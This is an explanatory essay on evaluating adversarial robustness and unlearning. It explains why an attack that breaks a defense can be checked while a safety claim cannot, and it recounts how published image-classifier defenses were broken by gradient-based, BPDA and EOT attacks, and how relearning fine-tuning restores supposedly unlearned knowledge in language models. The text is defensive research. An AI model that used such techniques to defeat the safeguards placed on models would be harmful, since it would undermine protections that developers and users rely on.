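# Why attacks on AI defenses can be verified and safety claims cannot: robustness and unlearning research

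## What a successful attack proves and what a failed attack proves

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models fail when someone tries to make them fail. The best-known method uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For instance, changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Researchers found such inputs more than a decade ago and have been proposing defenses ever since. The same cycle of attacks and defenses now extends to large language models, where developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests or try to remove a body of knowledge from a trained model entirely.

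*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that other researchers soon show most papers proposing defenses to be wrong, even though it estimated that only one paper re-examines old defenses for every ten that propose new ones. Part of the reason is that a working attack proves a defense fails, and anyone can check it by running it, while a failed attack proves very little because a better one may succeed. This difference also affects how much of the research could be automated. In autoresearch, an AI agent proposes a method, runs it, reads the score and tries again without a human at each step, so the results depend on the score being reliable. A successful attack's score shows that the attack works, but a defense's score depends on which attacks the tester ran.

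### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. If the attacker is unrestricted, the claim is false from the start, since an attacker who may replace a picture of a dog with one of a real cat, or flip bits in the model's weights, always succeeds. Vague restrictions make the claim unfalsifiable, because the defender can always reply that the attacker exceeded them.

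An attacker may want any error or one particular error. A malware author, for example, gains when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless, but gains nothing when it flags a harmless one as malicious. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the model, including its parameters (white-box access), to only its answers to queries (black-box access). Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a key secret if the key is easy to replace and cannot be extracted through queries.

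For images, a single number usually limits what the attacker may change. An image can be written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change every value by at most $\epsilon$, so the set of permitted changes is $\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the usual $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't have to obey this rule, but argue that a model that cannot withstand these small changes will almost certainly not withstand more realistic ones. The rule is therefore useful for finding failures, but passing a test under it is rather weak evidence that a model is safe.

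An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker works after the defender has fixed every detail, and that if the defender then changes something, the attacker gets to attack again.

### One example against all of them

Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The two rival claims about this image are

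$$\text{the defense holds: } \forall\,\delta\in\Delta,\; f(x+\delta)=y \qquad\qquad \text{the defense fails: } \exists\,\delta\in\Delta,\; f(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

The claim that a defense fails is the negation of the claim that it works, but failure takes far less work to prove. The attacker only has to hand over one altered image. A skeptic can then subtract the original, check that no value changed by more than $\epsilon$, and run the model once. The skeptic doesn't need to trust the attacker or understand how they found the image.

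Proving that the defense holds requires covering all of $\Delta$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with $\epsilon$ at 8/255 each can take up to 17 values, so there are up to $17^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{3780}$, permitted images. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast on all cases. Some models have a certificate (a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output on a given input), which covers all of $\Delta$ at once. For a model without one, the only evidence of robustness is its record against attacks.

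Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defenses, uses this definition. With $n$ test images, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ standing for 1 when the statement in the bracket is true and 0 when it is false,

$$\text{RA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

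The minimum makes this a worst-case measure: one bad $\delta$ sets an image's score to 0. Now replace $\Delta$ with the few altered images that some set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ actually produced, where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ returns. A minimum over fewer candidates can only be equal or larger, so

$$\text{RA}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

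Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value, because someone may yet discover a stronger attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* about AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind RobustBench's scores. Attacks alone do establish the true value when the measured accuracy is zero, since accuracy cannot be any lower. This was the case for a standard, undefended network that the paper examined, which classified 94.78 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0 percent under attack.

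### A worked bound

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of the 900, and attack B breaks 250, including 150 that A also breaks. Together the attacks break 300 + 250 − 150 = 400 images. The model also misclassified 100 images without any attack, so in the worst case it fails on at least 500 of the 1,000, and its robust accuracy is at most 50 percent.

If a third attack breaks 40 of the 500 survivors, the ceiling drops to 46 percent. If it breaks none, the ceiling stays at 50 percent. No attack can raise the ceiling, and these data set no lower limit, so the true figure may be 50 percent or 3 percent.

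The model still classifies 600 images correctly under attack A alone and 650 under attack B alone. A paper that tests each attack separately and quotes the worse result would therefore report 60 percent, ten points above the 50 percent its data support. Carlini and colleagues ask for the minimum across attacks to be taken for each image, as in the formula, though they add that the strongest single attack often comes close in practice. Averaging the results of the two attacks would overstate robustness even more, at 62.5 percent. RobustBench notes that Carlini criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

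Attack success rate, the share of attempts or test items on which an attack reaches its goal, needs a stated denominator. The 400 broken images are 44 percent of the 900 that the model got right before the attack, but 40 percent of all 1,000. RobustBlack notes that success rate equals one minus robust accuracy when the model has perfect accuracy before the attack.

### What repeated failure is worth

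Failed attacks also provide information, and part of it can be quantified. Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks independently from a fixed distribution, such as random prompts from a large pool of known tricks, and all of them fail. If the pool's true success rate were $p$, the chance of 300 straight failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p\approx 0.0099$, so at 95 percent confidence the pool's success rate is below about 1 percent. For $n$ attacks with no successes, the 95 percent upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

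The bound is valid only for prompts drawn from the pool. The 300 failed attacks put no limit on how often a new kind of prompt would succeed. Even within the pool, a 1 percent limit is reassuring only if the attacker chooses prompts at random. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for the bad input may find it directly. Lowering the statistical limit to one in a billion would take about three billion random tests with no failures.

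An attack may fail because the defense works, or because the attack has a bug, too few search steps, or badly chosen settings. Carlini and colleagues list checks for telling these apart. Any attack should succeed 100 percent of the time when it can change the picture without limit, because it can turn the picture into a different one. Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate. An attacker who can read the model's parameters should not do worse than one who cannot, and random guessing should not beat a directed search. A new attack should first succeed on a defense already known to be broken. A failed attack that passes these checks is much better evidence that the defense works than a failed attack nobody checked, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could probably satisfy their entire checklist.

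How much a failed attack proves also depends on how hard the attackers tried. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) describes security as a product of incentives, since a system that nobody has reason to attack looks secure until somebody has one. He notes that for several years hackers got past each new iPhone's restrictions within a few weeks of its release, despite Apple's considerable efforts, because there was a large market for the result. Few published defenses attract that much attention from attackers.

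### The same logic in unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. Ideally, the result would be equivalent to a model retrained from scratch without that data. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so practical methods adjust the existing weights to approximate that result. A relearning attack briefly trains the unlearned model further to test whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns. Anyone can run one on an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and sometimes on other models through a company's paid fine-tuning service.

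Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, took a language model that had unlearned Harry Potter text and trained it briefly on excerpts that don't contain the name Hermione Granger. The model then produced the name again. This kind of attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning was shallow, and less often as the unlearning went further. Such a result matters because, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the same further training should ideally not bring the content back in a model retrained without the data.

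A claim of removal therefore has the same form as a claim of robustness, except that the attacks are further training, clever prompts and manipulation of the model's internal states instead of pixel changes. A claim of tamper resistance, meaning that a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights, also has this form. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from their survey that current benchmarks can confirm when unlearning fails but cannot certify when it succeeds. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), passing a test supports a claim of removal only for the paths, attack conditions and times tested, not for unknown paths or the intervals between observations.

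### Herley's argument about necessity

Computer security faced this problem well before machine learning did, and Herley (2016) set it out carefully in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes indefinitely. Similarly, if someone predicts that attackers will guess a six-character password but sets no deadline, no period of safe use can refute the prediction. Herley had used such a password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

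No observation can refute the claim that a countermeasure is necessary for security. The counterexample would be a secure system that lacks the countermeasure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. One successful attack on a system that has the countermeasure, however, refutes the claim that it is sufficient.

Herley then rules out two obvious ways around this problem. A defender can redefine security as meeting a list of goals, which people can observe, but the claim that meeting those goals is necessary for avoiding harm is still irrefutable. Proofs do not help either, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption about what the attacker cannot do. But if a defender guards against something because they wrongly assume the attacker can do it, no period without attacks, however long, will reveal the mistake.

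The weaker claim that a countermeasure is better, rather than necessary, is also hard to test. If people with the countermeasure and people without it fare alike, its supporters can still explain the result. They can say that lifeboats also make no difference until a ship sinks, that attackers may be using an easier route for now, or that the attack may hit only one user in a million each year, too few for the study to detect. To make the claim testable, supporters have to state in advance the conditions under which the countermeasure must make a visible difference.

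Countermeasures therefore pile up, because evidence can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's main example is passwords. The usual advice is to make them long, complex, unique to each account and regularly changed, but he could find no testable claim that following it improves outcomes. Each rule may well be enough to stop some attack, but a user who treats them all as necessary faces an impossible task. Distinct random 40-bit passwords for 100 accounts would require memorizing 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. No one can rank the rules either, and Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely over which advice mattered. In a 2016 talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, he blamed slow progress in security on this failure to self-correct.

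The argument applies to machine learning with one amendment. Robust accuracy on a fixed test set, with a fixed $\Delta$, does not depend on future attacks. It is a property of a mathematical function, and we cannot measure it directly because $\Delta$ is too large to search exhaustively. A certificate for a model built without some component would therefore refute the claim that the component is necessary for robustness in that threat model, but would not show whether it is needed against attackers outside it. For defenses without certificates, the ratchet works much as Herley describes. Suppose a defender stacks three components, removes one and sees no change in the attack success rate. This shows that the component made no difference against those attacks, but it might make one against the next attack, so there is always a reason to keep it.

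### Progress by counterexample

Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extended the argument in a wider review of security research. They apply the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that some possible observation must be able to contradict a scientific theory, and they reject the excuse that security is exempt because its opponents are intelligent and adapt. They also insist on separating what follows from axioms, which is certain and concerns a mathematical system, from what people infer by observation, which concerns the world and may be wrong. They argue that the phrase "provable security" blurs this distinction. A proof is useful because it confines all doubt to its assumptions, but whether a real system meets those assumptions remains an empirical question.

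They also criticize attack papers for too often not stating which belief the attack tested. An attack is most informative when it severely tests something people believed, so breaking a system that everyone already thought was weak teaches little.

Böhme accepts that no method will guarantee that a large software system is free of flaws, but says security claims can still improve. Popper held that theories advance through conjecture and refutation. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, argued that even theorems develop this way, because counterexamples force mathematicians to sharpen their concepts and premises. In Böhme's version for security, researchers protect a system with some technique, find a vulnerability that remains, and repair both the system and the technique so that the technique handles the most general form of the problem. Then they repeat the process.

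Böhme's example of a proof that needed such repair is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers had proved that it keeps information confidential, but four years later the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in execution time. Böhme says the list of properties to prove was incomplete and now has to include that execution time does not depend on secrets.

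This answers the first half of Herley's argument well. There is more reason to trust a defense whose designers have responded to many attacks than one that nobody has tested, even if neither is proven. It doesn't answer the second half, because the loop adds protection for every counterexample and has no step for removing any, which is the ratchet Herley describes. The loop also ends when the search finds no further counterexample, which is again a failed attack.

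### When a break does not count

A demonstrated attack breaks a defense only if it shows that a published claim about the defense is false within that claim's own threat model. For example, defenders might claim robustness to input changes with an $L_2$ norm, or straight-line length, of at most 1.5. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker who succeeds with a longer change that is small by some other measure has done useful research but has not broken the defense, because the defenders made no claim about such changes.

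The attack must also have actually succeeded. With pixel limits, this can be checked mechanically, assuming that a small change doesn't alter the image's true label. With a language model, a judge, which can be a person or another model, has to decide whether the answer contains what the attacker wanted. Judges make mistakes, and can count a fluent but false answer as a success. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in part of their work. They also kept direct answers to the test questions out of the retraining data, because otherwise the model might simply have learned them again from that data.

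Finally, a successful attack often refutes the accuracy claimed for a defense, but the idea behind the defense may still be useful. If a defense claimed 99 percent accuracy under attack and later work reduced it to 80 percent, Carlini and colleagues want every subsequent paper to quote 80, because the original result is wrong. An accuracy of 80 percent may still be far better than no defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which documents attacks on thirteen defenses, similarly allows that some of the techniques may well improve robustness in another form, but says that any such claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

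## Published defenses for image classifiers and the attacks that broke them

Between 2017 and 2020, three papers retested 32 published defenses and detectors, nearly all for image classifiers, and 30 failed at least in part. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers, so these results come largely from one small circle of researchers. But they published the code for their attacks, so anyone can rerun it.

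### How attackers use gradients

An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how wrong the scores are, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker can use the same loss function and the same kind of algorithm, but keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to make the loss larger.

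The gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$ lists, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network yields all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker without it would have to nudge the 3,072 values one at a time to learn the same thing. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big).$$

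Each step moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss, and the projection keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\alpha$ at 1/255 and $\epsilon$ at 8/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and always has a positive gradient increases for eight steps and then stays at the limit.

A second attack, known as C&W after Carlini and David Wagner, sets no limit on the size of the change to the image and searches for the smallest one that makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen class. It minimizes the squared distance from the original image plus $c$ times a loss that falls as the score for that class rises relative to the others. The attack works badly when the loss varies by several orders of magnitude, because no single $c$ then balances the two terms.

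### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, defenses that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and researchers had begun trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They measured how often each detector caught an attack and how much the attacker had to distort the image to evade it.

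Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 percent of adversarial examples from older, weaker attacks. Against the stronger C&W attack, it caught 81 percent while wrongly flagging 28 percent of ordinary images. All ten failed once the attacker knew the detector and its parameters. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

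One of the ten defenses retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the retrained classifier flagged 98.5 percent of the examples that Carlini and Wagner's attack had produced against the original classifier. They then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, and it succeeded every time. The average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

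Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between adversarial and natural digits. The difference came from the image border, where natural MNIST images are almost always black and attacks leave faint traces. This was a quirk of MNIST that disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

The most resistant detector ran the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and flagged any image on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first included this measure of variation in the function their attack optimized, but the detector still caught 60 percent of their examples. The measure used the network's probabilities, which vary so widely that no value of $c$ worked. They then dropped the measure, sampled several fixed versions of the random network, and searched for an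 image that fooled all of them in the same way. Such an image produces little variation, and this attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to survive an adaptive attack by experts. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced them to distort images about five times as much, though people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

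### Gradient masking and the 2018 defenses

Researchers soon began routinely testing new defenses against PGD and similar attacks, and some defenses appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that a common reason was gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them.

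Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the slope of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps together, so this zero makes the entire gradient zero. PGD then has no direction to move in and fails. But an attacker can still move a pixel from 0.64 to 0.66, which makes it round up to 0.7. That change of 0.02 is within the usual limit of about 0.031, and it changes the value the classifier receives by 0.1.

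To get around this, the attacker substitutes a usable slope. Many defenses put a cleaning step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and the cleaned image closely resembles the original, so $g(x)\approx x$. The slope of $x$ with respect to itself is 1, which suggests the approximation

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the gradient as if the cleaning step weren't there, uses it to adjust the image, and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The real defense has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and his colleagues replaced it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless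 against another.

Rounding produces what is called a shattered gradient. Defenses can also add randomness, so that a gradient computed from one random draw points the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). One defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its paper reported 32.8 percent accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced accuracy to 0. A third group of defenses feeds the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, and the attacker finds a way around the long computation.

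Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the nine defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six was a detector that its developers said they had not intended as a defense. Defense-GAN, the one partly broken, replaces each image with the nearest one that an image-generating model can produce. The attackers found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time because the real version found the nearest image imprecisely, which often spoiled the attack.

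### One defense from claim to refutation

Thermometer encoding was one of the six. Its designers thought that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so they tried to break that linearity. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like a thermometer filled to that level. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the pixel exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

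PGD can't run directly on such a code, so the paper introduced a new attack and also used it to train the network on adversarial examples. It reported 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.031$ with this training, and 50 percent for the encoding without it.

In their own results, adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while a new attack with full access to the defended network cut it only to 80 percent. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so that attack was evidently missing adversarial examples that existed.

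Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the true encoding in the forward pass and replaced each on-off entry in the backward pass with a ramp,

$$\hat\tau_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1\big).$$

The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel is above the threshold, so the gradient again indicates whether to brighten or darken the pixel. Without the special training, accuracy fell to 1 percent at half the permitted change and to 0 at the full amount. With it, the original attack reproduced the reported 80 percent accuracy, but the new attack lowered accuracy to 30 percent because the training had prepared the network only for the weaker original attack. The same training without the encoding gave roughly 50 percent, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

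### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Researchers largely responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that the share of defense papers that tried this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate of the whole field. But they kept every defense they first picked, and the researchers behind twelve of them confirmed the findings.

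The table compares reported and retested accuracy for two of the 2018 defenses and six of the 2020 ones, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Retested | $\epsilon$ | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 0.031 | 50% | 0.16% |
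| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | 0.031 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 2020 | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

Accuracy did not collapse in the last three rows, but the mixup defense added almost nothing, because the underlying network already had 42.5 percent robust accuracy without it.

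The k-Winners-Take-All defense was designed to mask the gradient. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which values survive and makes the output jump. The gradient at any one point is therefore accurate only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall direction in which to change the image.

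Well-known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses. The original evaluators had not chosen techniques well suited to the particular defense they were testing.

### Why the authors' own attacks failed

Part of the explanation is motive. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have spent months building a defense easily come to believe in it, particularly when the first attacks fail, and then have to try as hard as they can to break it. A successful attack would leave them without a paper. They also couldn't learn much about attacking defenses from published work. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that many authors copied an attack that had worked on an earlier defense because papers usually described the final attack and left out the failed attempts that led to it.

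Some evaluations stopped their attacks too soon. The evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defense, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, used ten PGD steps of size $\epsilon/10$. Ten such steps cover a distance of exactly $\epsilon$, so a pixel could reach its limit only by moving in the same direction every time. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and 10 percent with 250. Running the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7 percent, even though further steps had made no difference, which is normally a sign that an attack has converged. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, lowered it to 5 percent and then to 0.

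Other attacks optimized the wrong objective. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, and the class whose detector gives the highest score wins. The attack in the original paper tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Even a perfect optimizer could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which would leave the answer unchanged. The replacement attack took each wrong class in turn and pushed its score above all the others.

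A detector called The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift in a suspicious way, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than natural images. Attacks that seek the smallest change do produce unstable images, because they stop at the boundary between two classes, while PGD produces images on which the network is abnormally confident. The detector caught both. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and also made it stable under noise. This reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4 percent to 0. The detector had relied on properties of existing attacks that a new attack doesn't need to share, a subtler version of the mistake made with the MNIST borders in 2017.

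Finally, some evaluations contained bugs. The error-correcting-codes defense combined several networks through a chain of logarithms and exponentials. These should have cancelled out, but in floating-point arithmetic they destroyed the gradient. Removing them and making some standard improvements to the attack produced most of the fall in accuracy under attack, from 57 percent to under 5.

### Sabre and the one-line fix

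The most thoroughly documented bug is in Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an input before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2024. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11 percent of the time against Sabre, compared with 29 percent against the state of the art. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0 by changing one line of code.

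The published results already included impossible accuracies. One was 92.66 percent at $\epsilon=0.5$, a perturbation limit that lets an attacker turn every image the same solid gray. In another, on a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57 percent without an attack to 95.68 percent under 20 steps of PGD.

Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a cruder one. BPDA had been used to expose weak defenses in 2018, but here it made Sabre appear more robust than it was. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5 percent. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0, as did accuracy on CIFAR-10.

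The authors then released three more versions. The second added a rounding step that the paper had not described, with a formula meant to give it a gradient. A mistake in the formula made its slope negative almost everywhere, so each step of the attack moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini put a BPDA wrapper back in, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. He had trained the CIFAR-10 model himself because the authors had not yet supplied one. The third version came with a model but rounded without a gradient formula, so the gradient was zero and the defense appeared to have 90 percent robust accuracy. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples, turned it back on to test them, and measured 0 percent robust accuracy.

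The fourth version no longer included the rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reversed the steps with a minus sign, and accuracy fell to 4 percent, below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. He did not work out why this succeeded, and the authors did not agree to check the examples he sent them. The first break is better established because the authors acknowledged it.

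Sabre's authors never tried a careful adaptive attack, so their paper doesn't show that such an attack can miss a weakness. In their reply, they said they had taken "adaptive" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also defended the accuracy at $\epsilon=0.5$ by saying that adversarial examples may exist even when a given attack doesn't find them. That is true, but it applies equally to every failed attack in their own evaluation.

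### Adversarial training

The two ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not break both used adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that lasted. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

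The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the network's loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep that worst-case loss low. In practice, each round of training runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

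Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47 percent accuracy for Madry's version on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.031$. Their attacks worked on many images, but not on enough to contradict the paper's reported results, and Madry and his coauthors had already run the tests that reveal masked gradients. The other unbroken defense, a variant called cascade adversarial training, had only 15 percent accuracy at half that $\epsilon$. It counted as unbroken because its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16 percent.

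Later attacks have lowered such results gradually. In 2020, an attack with a better loss function took 18 points off asymmetrical adversarial training, which extends the idea to detectors, but doubling the number of attack steps and restarting the attack ten times took off only one more. In 2024, Carlini still put the attack success rate against ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at 11 percent for $\epsilon=0.3$. Better versions of adversarial training have meanwhile raised the scores, and Carlini described it as the main method behind the strongest defenses of 2024. The Sabre paper cited a 29 percent attack success rate for the state of the art, which corresponds to roughly 71 percent robust accuracy if the rate counts all test images.

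None of this proves that 47 or 71 percent is the true figure. The formula uses the worst change in all of $\Delta$, but PGD supplies only the worst one it finds. If PGD consistently misses some kind of change, the network never trains on it and the evaluation never counts it. This has already happened in a few defenses that combined adversarial training with another method. The k-Winners-Take-All network whose accuracy fell to 0.16 percent had also been adversarially trained, but its jumps had disabled the attack used in that training. With plain adversarial training, the gradients appear to be useful for finding attacks, and many capable people have tried for years to do much better than PGD without success. This is good evidence of a kind that none of the broken defenses had, but it still consists of failed attacks.

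Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against changes that are limited in how much they alter each pixel gains only limited robustness to changes whose size is measured differently. In 2018, researchers still found it hard to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

### Guidance, standard attacks and tests of the tests

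In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues turned these failures into a checklist. Besides the checks for a malfunctioning attack, they recommend trying an attack that ignores gradients, adding random noise, removing parts of the defense one at a time, and not padding a paper with near-identical attacks. They also discourage tests against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker in 2017 only to show how weak some detectors were. They later regretted not having said so explicitly, and discouraged others from citing their paper to justify such tests.

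The checklist helps only if someone applies it. Carlini counted seven recommendations that the Sabre paper didn't follow, yet the reviewers accepted it. When he gave GPT-4 the checklist and a picture of the paper and asked what looked suspicious in particular passages, it identified both of the impossible results. The Sabre team objected that generative models shouldn't judge research.

Researchers have become more likely to release the code for their defenses. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from 2017 because they couldn't get the code, even after asking for it. Four of the nine ICLR defenses from 2018 had complete code available. All thirteen defenses examined in 2020 had code that was public or shared on request. Access to the code makes attacks much easier to build, and it also let Carlini find the bug in Sabre.

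AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, addresses weak optimization. It is a fixed set of varied attacks that need no tuning, so researchers can't accidentally weaken it by choosing a poor step size. RobustBench can use it to rank defenses because they all face the same attacks. The set isn't tailored to each defense, and Croce and Hein describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks. They had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while hand-built attacks broke them completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace hand-built attacks, a claim that researchers have since tested with AI agents. Sabre's developers also ran AutoAttack and reported that it did no better than PGD.

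Even a well-known attack can fail because of its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defenses. It has compared 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes and keeps the best adversarial example each one finds, whereas many software libraries return the result of the last step.

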